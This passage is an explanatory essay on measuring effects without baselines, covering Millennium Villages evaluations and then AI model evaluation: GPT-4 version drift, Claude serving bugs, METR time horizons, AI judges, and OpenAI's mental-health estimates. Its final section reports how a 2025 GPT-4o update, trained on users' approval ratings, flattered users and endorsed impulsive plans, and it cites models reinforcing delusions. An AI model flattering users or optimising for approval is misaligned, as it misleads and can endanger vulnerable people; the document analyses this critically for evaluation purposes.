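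The stunting results also call for caution. In Sauri, 62% of young children were stunted at the start, about twice the share in rural Nyanza. The Nigerian site also started far above its region, at 78% against about 50%, and stunting there fell by 29 percentage points more than in the surrounding area. The Ghanaian site started level with its region, at 25%, and the estimated effect was zero. The project may have helped most where hunger was worst. But it chose areas with high malnutrition, and some of them may have been going through a few bad years. If so, regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and comparing trends would not correct for it.

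The project's leaders replied that the surrounding areas were a misleading comparison because other organisations were providing similar help there. Clemens and Demombynes answered that the Millennium Villages would also have received other aid without the project. They were right to count that aid in the counterfactual, because a donor deciding whether to fund more of these villages needs to know what the project adds to the work governments and charities already do.

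### A child-mortality rate rebuilt from mothers' memories

The project added comparison villages in its third year. In *The effect of an integrated multisector model*, Pronyk, Muniz and colleagues (2012) reported on nine sites and nine matched areas. For most outcomes they had no baseline from the comparison villages, so they could only compare the two groups in year three. For child mortality, their main outcome, they reconstructed a baseline by asking women in both groups when each of their children had been born and whether the child had survived. They used the answers to calculate death rates for the five years before the project and for its first three years.

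| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Five years before | First three years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Villages | 113.3 | 88.7 | −24.6 |
| Comparison villages | 90.3 | 96.2 | +5.9 |
| Difference | +23.0 | −7.5 | −30.5 |

The estimated effect of 30.5 fewer deaths was statistically significant, but three quarters of it comes from the reconstructed baseline. In the project's first three years, the two groups differed by only 7.5 deaths. Pronyk and colleagues acknowledge that mothers may have left out some earlier deaths, but argue that this would have happened equally in both groups. That seems plausible, since the same teams asked both groups the same questions. Their second argument, that regression to the mean cannot explain the result because all the mortality figures come from one survey, is weaker. If the project chose places that had been through unusually hard years,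 deaths would tend to fall afterwards even if one survey recorded them all.

Recall was less suitable for household wealth. Pronyk and colleagues asked people which of eight assets they owned and which they had owned three years earlier. An index of these assets rose by 19.3 points in the Millennium Villages and 20.5 in the comparison villages, so the project appeared to have no effect. Fuller and his colleagues found large errors in this kind of answer, though over six years rather than three. If families in both groups remembered owning more than they had, the survey may have missed some of the project's effect.

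The article's most striking claim was that child mortality had fallen by 7.8% a year in the Millennium Villages, three times as fast as the 2.6% in rural areas of the same countries. This claim did not use the comparison villages. Within days, Demombynes and Prydz pointed out in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality* that both figures were wrong.

The 7.8% treats the two periods as three years apart. But the middle of the five years before the project is 2.5 years before it began, and the middle of its first three years is 1.5 years after. The periods are therefore four years apart:

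- Over three years: 1 − (88.7 / 113.3)^(1/3) = 7.8% a year
- Over four years: 1 − (88.7 / 113.3)^(1/4) = 5.9% a year

The 2.6% figure covered 2001 to 2010, much of it before the project. Child mortality began to fall faster in several of the countries around the middle of the decade. According to the two most recent national surveys from each country, it fell by an average of 6.4% a year, slightly faster than in the Millennium Villages.

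Pronyk accepted the correction and withdrew the claim, according to Straight Statistics' *Development gurus forced to eat humble pie*. Sachs also agreed that the project villages should be compared with national trends over the same years. The corrected article kept the estimate based on the comparison villages. The charity evaluator GiveWell noted that mortality had still fallen more in the project villages than in the comparison villages, but it had substantial concerns about selection bias and advised against taking the result at face value.

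The two comparisons lead to very different conclusions. If mortality in the Millennium Villages had started at 113.3 deaths and fallen by 6.4% a year, it would have reached 87 after four years without any special effect of the project. It actually reached 88.7. The project looks effective only when compared with villages where mortality did not fall at all, while it was falling quickly across their countries. Chance could explain why those villages did so badly, because the interval for their change runs from a fall of 14 deaths to a rise of 26. They may also have been a poor match.

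### Comparison villages chosen ten years later

When the project ended in 2015, its team commissioned a new evaluation. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, accepted that the 2010 report was wrong to describe before-after differences as impacts. They also set aside the project's baseline data because they doubted its quality. They registered their plan before collecting any new data. In each of ten countries, they chose five areas that had resembled the project's core villages around 2005.

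The evaluators chose comparison areas using geographical data such as soil, temperature and travel time to the nearest city. In seven countries, they could also match areas on wealth, education and health, using DHS data from 2006 or earlier. They excluded anywhere within 10 km of a Millennium Village and picked a village at random within each chosen area. In 2015 they surveyed about 300 households in each country's core villages and another 300 in its comparison villages.

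The results favoured the project on 30 of 40 outcomes, and no outcome was significantly worse. A few of the averages across the ten sites:

| Outcome in 2015 | Millennium Villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a bednet | 94% | 68% |
| Births with a skilled attendant | 91% | 69% |
| Farming households using mineral fertiliser | 66% | 33% |
| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | 62 | 85 |
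| Households with a mobile phone | 72% | 69% |
| People living on less than $1.25 a day | 60% | 60% |

The gap in phone ownership could easily be due to chance, which fits what Clemens and Demombynes had found in Sauri and Ghana. The project also made no detectable difference to poverty as measured by consumption, although families owned more assets. It met about a third of its targets.

Mitchell and colleagues compare the villages only at follow-up, so they rely on matching to remove any other differences between them. How well the matching worked depends on the old data. They had no DHS data for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, and matched on geography alone there. In Nigeria and Ethiopia, even the smallest comparison village had more households than the largest Millennium Village. The three countries without DHS data also showed the largest overall effects. Mitchell and colleagues recognise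 that this could reflect poor matching, a project that really worked best there, or some of both.

They also couldn't match villages on political support or community involvement. A village with an energetic council might have obtained a clinic or free bednets from the government without the project. But the pattern of results is roughly what a real effect would produce. Gaps tended to be large for things the project supplied directly, such as bednets and fertiliser. The estimated effect on malaria, which also depends on many other factors, was less than half as large as the effect on bednet ownership.

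Total spending in the Millennium Villages Project fell from $132 per person a year in the first half of the project to $109 in the second, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know whether the effects had faded as well. Conditions in the Millennium Villages mostly improved between 2010 and 2015, but nobody had surveyed the new comparison villages in 2010. No statistical adjustment can recover how those villages changed over the same period, so the researchers could not tell whether the project's effect had grown or shrunk.

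### Northern Ghana, with a baseline from the start

A later Millennium Village site, in northern Ghana, had a proper baseline. The British government paid for an independent evaluation, which the consultancy Itad managed. Before the project began in 2012, the evaluators chose two comparison villages for each project village, one nearby and one farther away, using census data and visits to the area. They interviewed 755 households in the project villages and 1,496 in the comparison villages. They returned every year from 2013 to 2016 and lost fewer than 5% of the households.

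The results were much less favourable. *Aiming High and Falling Low* (2020), an analysis of the data by Edoardo Masset, Jorge Hombrados and Arnab Acharya, found some benefits, including higher incomes, but no effect on child mortality, undernutrition or poverty as measured by consumption. It concluded that the project had been ineffective.

In *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project*, Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why the two evaluations disagree. They were hardly neutral, since all four had helped to write the 2018 evaluation, Jeffrey Sachs had led the project, and Sonia Sachs had overseen its health programmes. They disclose this and say they tried to judge both studies impartially.

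| | 2018 evaluation | Northern Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10 | 1 |
| Length of project | 10 years | 4 years 7 months |
| Comparison villages chosen | At the end | At the start |
| Household baseline in both groups | No | Yes |
| Follow-up surveys | 1 | 4 |
| Main result | Better on 30 of 40 outcomes | Few clear effects |

Several of these differences concern the place and the project. The project ran for less than half as long in northern Ghana as at the older sites, where it had spent the first two or three years mostly building clinics, schools and roads and training staff. Effects also varied widely among the ten older sites, so one site could have disappointing results even if the average was good. The shorter duration would be a more convincing explanation if the project had not originally promised results within five years, although Gelman and colleagues report that nobody expected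 the Ghanaian site to meet all its goals so quickly.

Even with a baseline, a single site has another weakness, because the effects of local events can be mistaken for effects of the project. The project villages lay close together, so a local drought or a new road might have affected most of them and few of the comparison villages. The difference-in-differences estimate would then include the effect of the drought or road. With ten sites, the effects of such events are more likely to average out.

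Other differences come from the design. Gelman and colleagues accept that Masset and his colleagues, who evaluated the project in Ghana, had better data for ruling out earlier differences between the villages, and that these earlier differences may account for some of the disagreement. They also criticise Masset and his colleagues for assuming that the effect was the same every year. If the effect grew, the estimate would understate what the project had achieved by the end.

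Gelman and colleagues also object, fairly, that Masset and his colleagues treated results that were not statistically significant as if they were zero. Because the data came from only one site, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out useful benefits. But the Ghanaian results also do little to confirm the larger effects in the 2018 evaluation, since they are consistent with a wide range of effects.

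Gelman and colleagues conclude that the project probably had positive effects on average, and that these varied from place to place and took several years to appear. They admit they cannot tell from the available data which differences between the studies produced the different results. They also consider the lack of a control group from the beginning a shortcoming. The project's leaders had argued at the time that they were testing whether villages could carry out proven measures on a fixed budget, and that they could not afford to offer the same help to other villages later.

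The northern Ghana data could still help to separate the effect of study design from that of location. An evaluator could set aside the 2012 household baseline, match the villages again using only the kinds of data available for the older sites, and compare them in 2016 alone. If this comparison showed large benefits where the full data show small ones, the missing baselines would be a likely reason for the favourable results of 2018. If the effects were still small, the reason would more probably be northern Ghana itself or the shorter project.

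## Testing an AI system against its earlier versions

An AI model is a set of stored numbers, so a developer who has kept an earlier version can run it again today, whereas nobody can go back and survey a village as it was in 2010. To find out whether an update changed the answers, an evaluator can give both versions the same prompts on the same day. The old version's answers show what would have happened without the update. Because a stored model does not learn or age and the prompts are identical, any difference in the answers must come from the update, a change in the instrument, or chance.

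### A fixed set of prompts

Suppose the help-desk company wants to check an update to its assistant. It collects several hundred old tickets, writes down what counts as a correct reply, and runs the old and new versions on every ticket. It also records everything else that could alter a reply, including the exact model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools the model can use, and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is).

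Because of that randomness, the same version can answer the same ticket correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the company should run the old version at least twice. If it scores 90% and then 88%, a two-point fall after the update is weak evidence that the update made the system worse. Running each ticket several times reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having too few tickets, or tickets unlike the ones customers send.

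How many prompts would reveal a fall from 90% to 85%? With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and with different prompts for each version, the number per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / 0.05² ≈ 683

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, for the same reason that a panel measures change more precisely than fresh samples. Let b be the share of prompts that only the old version gets right, and c the share that only the new version gets right. The fall in the share of correct answers is b − c, and the term in square brackets becomes b + c − (b − c)². If b is 8% and c is 3%, about 340 prompts are enough.

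Detecting small falls takes far more prompts. If each version is tested on different prompts, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 prompts per version, and detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes nearly 15,000.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a tolerable fall in advance and testing whether the true fall exceeds it, since not every fall matters. The paper is about models that predict diagnoses and risks, but the idea applies equally to a chatbot. Testing against a tolerable fall requires more prompts. If the company tolerates a fall of two points, a true fall of five exceeds the limit by only three, and detecting that takes about 1,900 prompts per version instead of 683.

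Dolin and colleagues also point out that a model can become less accurate because the patients it is used for have changed. A fixed set of prompts can't show this, since the prompts still describe the earlier patients. It also won't reveal faults that the prompts don't test for, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered at the same time. One task was to say whether a number was prime. The March version answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers and the June version for 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

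All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test containing only primes, this change in the usual answer looks like a loss of ability. They concluded that the usual answer had changed and that neither version could really test for primes.

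Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular one. Developers regularly fine-tune models, and this cheap round of extra training can change a model's behaviour greatly while leaving most of its capabilities alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar objection to how Chen and colleagues tested computer code. The June version had begun to add text around its code, so the output no longer ran as it stood, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

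Chen and colleagues revised their paper that October and added 500 composite numbers. The first two rows below are worked out from the published totals and the earlier results for primes.

| Correct answers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version recognised 70% of the composites in the revised test, which suggests some skill, but a rule based only on the last digit would match its overall score of about 84%. The rule calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise. It does well because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of these are even or end in 5. It would have recognised none of the composites Narayanan and Kapoor used, which had no factor below 30.

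That match may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely and judged the reasoning mostly sound. Even so, a score of 84% on these numbers is weak evidence that a model can test for factors, and the drop to 51% doesn't show that the model lost that ability.

The evidence for a change in behaviour is much stronger. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June because the model usually gave only the verdict. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% and made practically no difference in June. In a second arithmetic task, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the answers again became very short. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the prime test, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

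So the two teams were largely answering different questions. A firm whose product depended on that prompt did have a problem in June, even if rewording the prompt would have solved it. An evaluator measuring behaviour should give both versions the same prompt. To measure capability, the evaluator should look for the best prompt for each version, then compare the versions on questions not used in the search. In lecture slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models.

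Drops this large may be unusual. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were under 5%.

### The same model on faulty servers

A model's answers can get worse while the model stays the same, so comparing version names can miss a decline. In early August 2025, users of Claude began to report poorer responses, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces to three bugs in the systems that ran the models.

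The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

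The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had unknowingly been hiding it since December 2024 with a workaround for a related fault. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

The help desk calculation shows why ordinary tests would have struggled to detect the first bug in its early weeks. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a success rate of 90% would have dropped only to 89.3%, and detecting that drop takes about 28,000 prompts per version. The real drop was probably smaller, because Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In the worst hour, on the same assumption, about 100 prompts would have been enough, but only if they had gone through the same routing as users' messages.

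Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not at first connect them with the traffic change. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and build better tools for investigating users' reports.

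This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check most of it, including its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users complained again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product built around the models:

| Change | Introduced | Undone |
|---|---|---|
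| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Developers who used the models directly through the company's programming interface were unaffected. An evaluator testing the models that way would have found nothing wrong, so a baseline for a product has to be measured on the whole product. The deletion bug also appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, and few sets of test prompts would include such a pause. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug even harder for staff to reproduce.

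The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of tests before Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each line did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop. Among many evaluations, one will probably dip by chance, but this one dipped for both models tested, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic does not say how many prompts or evaluations it used. Removing the instruction was sensible anyway, because doing so had little downside.

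Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions, to have more of its staff use the public version, and to release risky changes gradually. If it randomly chooses which users get a change first, those still on the old version can serve as a comparison group.

In both years, users complained before the company's tests found the cause. But complaints make a poor baseline, because their number also depends on how many people use the product and whether others are already complaining. Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

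### One model with several time horizons

A model's score can also change because the test changed, much as the Census Bureau's new wording raised the share of firms reporting AI use. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, then at 320 minutes in January 2026 using a new set of tasks. Because the model was the same, the 11% increase is not evidence of progress in AI.

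METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only slightly to new evaluation software. The additional long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 considerably more precise. The upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate (about 21 hours) to 2.3 times (about 12 hours). The 31-minute difference between the old and new estimates is very small compared with that uncertainty.

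In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it used regularisation, a penalty that restrains the curve fitted to a model's successes and failures. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, less than the original figure.

The correction had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it changes the trend as well as the level. Suppose the horizon grew from 50 minutes for an old model to 300 for a new one. If the correction lowers the new model's figure by 20% and leaves the old one unchanged, growth drops from sixfold to 4.8-fold.

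METR handles the break better than the Census Bureau did. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results from the old and new tasks as separate series and gives a figure for Opus 4.5 in both, which provides the overlap that the survey lacked. But the overlap consists of only one model. The new tasks raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11%, and they might raise a weaker model's by much less, or lower it.

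METR will have to change the tasks again. METR (2026) reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeed at too many tasks for the set to measure them well. With few failures left, the estimate depends increasingly on how the analyst fits the curve. Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but METR would again need to run them alongside the old ones to link the results.

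### When the marker is also a model

Many companies use a second language model, called an AI judge, to score replies, because people can't read enough of them. The judge can also change, and its supplier may not announce it. Even a small change to its instructions can greatly affect its judgments. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three products that write doctors' notes. Rewording only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

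Replacing a judge model with a newer one doesn't reliably improve the judging. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on answers that people had already rated. Moving from the smallest model in one family to the next size up raised agreement with the human verdicts from 46% to 62% on one set of 419 pairs of answers. Successive releases of a second family showed no statistically significant differences, and the latest of them changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Having the same judge vote several times hardly helped, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

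One solution is to keep a fixed set of old replies that people have scored, and have the judge score them again at regular intervals. If the judge's scores for these replies move by more than chance, the judge must have changed. Suppose the help desk's average score falls from 0.80 to 0.74 while the fixed set's average falls from 0.75 to 0.71. The judge accounts for 0.04 of the help desk's fall and the assistant for the other 0.02.

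This is difference-in-differences, with the frozen replies as the comparison group, and it assumes that the judge has become equally strict about both kinds of reply. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that this assumption can easily fail. In that study, stricter instructions lowered a judge's scores for general answers by 0.15 on helpfulness but raised them slightly on verbosity, and lowered its overall scores for summaries by 0.23. The frozen replies should therefore resemble the ones the company wants to judge.

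Li also tested how many frozen replies a team needs. He switched the judge from one Gemini model to another partway through a simulated stream of replies. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Frozen replies | How often the judge re-scored one | Runs that detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | After every 20 new replies | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | After every 8 | 37 of 60 |
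| 200 | After every 5 | 60 of 60 |

On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the largest set detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. These results come from one researcher, who made the change himself, and a real update could be subtler.

Teams often run a significance test after every new score and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li used a method that keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a set limit no matter how often a team tests, and it raised false alarms in about 3% of those streams.

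Rescoring frozen replies shows only whether the judge's scoring of those replies has changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of fresh cases. In their example, a program that writes up consultations starts to leave out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover such advice, its scores stay the same for both new and frozen notes, and only someone who compares the new notes with what the doctor said will notice the omission.

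Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn that a judge is no longer a neutral measure once a team uses it to choose between versions. If the team tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it partly selects for flaws the judge overlooks. The score can then rise while the notes get worse. They would compare the new version with the old one on cases that weren't used to make the choice, with reviewers who don't know which version wrote which note.

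### After a version is withdrawn

A team that still has the old version can correct most of these mistakes later by writing new prompts, fixing a setting or switching to a better judge, and then running both versions again. Once the supplier withdraws the old version, the team has only the answers it saved. A new judge can still score those answers alongside the new version's, but the team can't run the old version with new prompts or corrected settings.

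If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version of GPT-4, Narayanan and Kapoor could not have tested it on composite numbers that summer. The saved answers covered only primes, so nobody could have told from them whether the March version recognised primes or called every number prime. Narayanan and Kapoor noted at the time that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months.

A withdrawn model can't be run on METR's new tasks, so any comparison with later models has to use tasks it was tested on before its withdrawal. If a team never tested the old version, its first measurement of the new one is a late baseline. The team can look for published results on the old version, but those rarely use the same prompts and settings as the team's tests.

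Downloadable models, such as the Qwen3 models Yang and colleagues used as judges, avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy, but the copy preserves only the model. The problems with Claude in 2025 and 2026 came from servers, settings and instructions, and reproducing an old product requires those too. Users seldom have them, and the supplier may not have kept them all.

Preparing is easiest while both versions are still running. The team can give the old version more prompts, and more varied ones, than it currently needs, run each prompt several times, and save the full answers with every setting it can record. Even where the team expects no trouble, it should include questions with different right answers, such as both prime and composite numbers in a test of whether numbers are prime, because it can't add the missing questions once the old version stops running.

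## Effects on users measured only after release

Even a developer that keeps its old models can't return users to the way they were before they first used one. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published its initial estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis. There were no matching figures from before those people began using the chatbot.

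### How OpenAI counted users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of conversation are:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

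The same person can appear in more than one row. In the first row, the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system based on the guides to flag conversations. A flag is not a diagnosis, because the system could mistakenly flag someone writing a crime novel. It will also miss someone in danger who only asks ChatGPT for recipes.

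Detection errors matter more when the event is rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users. If only 500 were planning suicide, a system that also caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.11% of everyone else would again flag about 1,500. Both systems wrongly flag less than 0.2% of the people who are not at risk, yet the true number is twice as high in the first case. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method can change the figures a lot. It did not publish the system's error rates with the estimates.

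### What the rates can say about cause

Even rough figures show that many people may be in danger. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

The figures don't show how many of those people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. If 1,500 users in a million show such signs, the same 1,500 might have been suicidal anyway. It's also possible that only 1,400 would have been and the chatbot harmed 100 more, or that 1,700 would have been and it helped 200. OpenAI would report 0.15% in all three cases.

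OpenAI measures signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations, so it could not have collected a baseline before ChatGPT existed. A baseline would need an outcome that researchers can measure without the product, such as answers to a health survey or hospital visits. OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare with existing surveys of the general population, because those surveys often ask whether someone has had suicidal thoughts in the past year, whereas OpenAI counts people who reveal a suicide plan to ChatGPT in a particular week.

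People also turn to chatbots because they are already distressed. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% overall and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Users could therefore have a high rate of distress even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's health.

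Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. As Digital Trends notes, these links do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. Transcripts of individual cases can show whether a model encouraged someone to act, which OpenAI's population figures cannot. They don't reveal what that person would have done otherwise, or how common such cases are.

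### Fewer undesired responses and users' health

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It reported that responses falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common. The figures come from three kinds of comparison:

| Area | Fall in live conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Acceptable responses in hard tests, August and October | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
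|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version of the model came out. The company later ran them on that version too, which provided a baseline for the model but not for its users.

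But the choice of test questions probably exaggerates the improvement, through the same regression to the mean seen with road junctions. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, that model scores 0% and the second scores 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August version still passed some of the tests, but it biases the comparison in the same direction.

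Live conversations avoid this problem, although October's conversations may have differed from August's. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to judge it, so the model could score better against the guides without improving by other standards. The clinicians' ratings, which are a useful check on this, also favoured the new model, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

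All these figures measure what the model wrote. Suppose poor replies to people in distress fell from 20 in every 100 to 7, a drop of 65%. A reply that recommends a helpline counts towards that drop whether the user calls the helpline, ignores the advice or moves to another chatbot. Better replies probably help some people, but researchers would have to follow users after the conversation ends to find out how many.

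### Later rounds and outside tests

OpenAI does not seem to have published a second round of the user figures by October 2026. Its February update contained none. The company had warned that its guides and detection tools would keep changing, so later figures might not be comparable with the first.

A second round could also mislead because ChatGPT's users have changed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from spring 2025, mentions 500 million weekly users, and the company reported 900 million the following February. Suppose that 0.20% of the original 500 million showed signs of suicidal planning and that the rate among the 400 million newcomers was 0.09%. The overall rate would fall to 0.15% even if nobody's health had changed. OpenAI could group users by how long they had used ChatGPT. It could also run the old and new detection systems on the same conversations, if its privacy rules allow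 that.

OpenAI has instead published new tests of its models. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents realistic conversations developed with more than 80 mental health experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies, and that OpenAI warns the mix of topics does not match how often they arise in ChatGPT. The benchmark can show whether a new model handles an emergency better than an old one, but not whether emergencies have become rarer.

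Outside researchers have mostly tested models too. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported on more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, although Transluce depended on OpenAI and other developers for some of its data and access.

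Transluce could test the older models, which were no longer available in the consumer apps, only through the developer interface. The apps may have had other safeguards or instructions, so the older models' scores may not reflect what ordinary users saw.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, also used simulated conversations, 48,540 of them with ten models. It scored whether each model behaved in ways that experts consider good or bad for people. Despite the benchmark's name, the scores measure behavior that is likely to affect people, and the effects themselves still have to be measured in humans.

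Some outside tests measure the product only once. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study in which OpenAI's health tool underestimated the urgency of more than half of the scenarios that doctors considered emergencies. A single test can't show a trend, but it becomes a baseline if the researchers repeat it with the same scenarios after an update.

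### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had both a baseline and a comparison group when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but it still missed the main problem. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's checks before the release.

The company first ran the new version on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff then chatted with the model, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Users seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns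 of use.

An A/B test is a strong design if the company chooses the users at random. But none of the checks that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely.

The update also introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the company was training the model to win users' approval and then judging the result by that approval, so greater sycophancy would have looked like an improvement. In its first explanation, quoted in a post on its community forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

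OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI used the previous version as a comparison in the A/B test and as a safe replacement afterwards. With a suitable test, it could also have used that version as a baseline for sycophancy by giving both versions the same prompts. The company said it would add such tests to its release process.

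It was a baseline for judging that one update, however, not the overall effect of sycophantic chatbots. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. If the old version flattered users in 30% of conversations and the new one in 50%, comparing them would show the 20-point increase but not the 30% rate that existed before the update.

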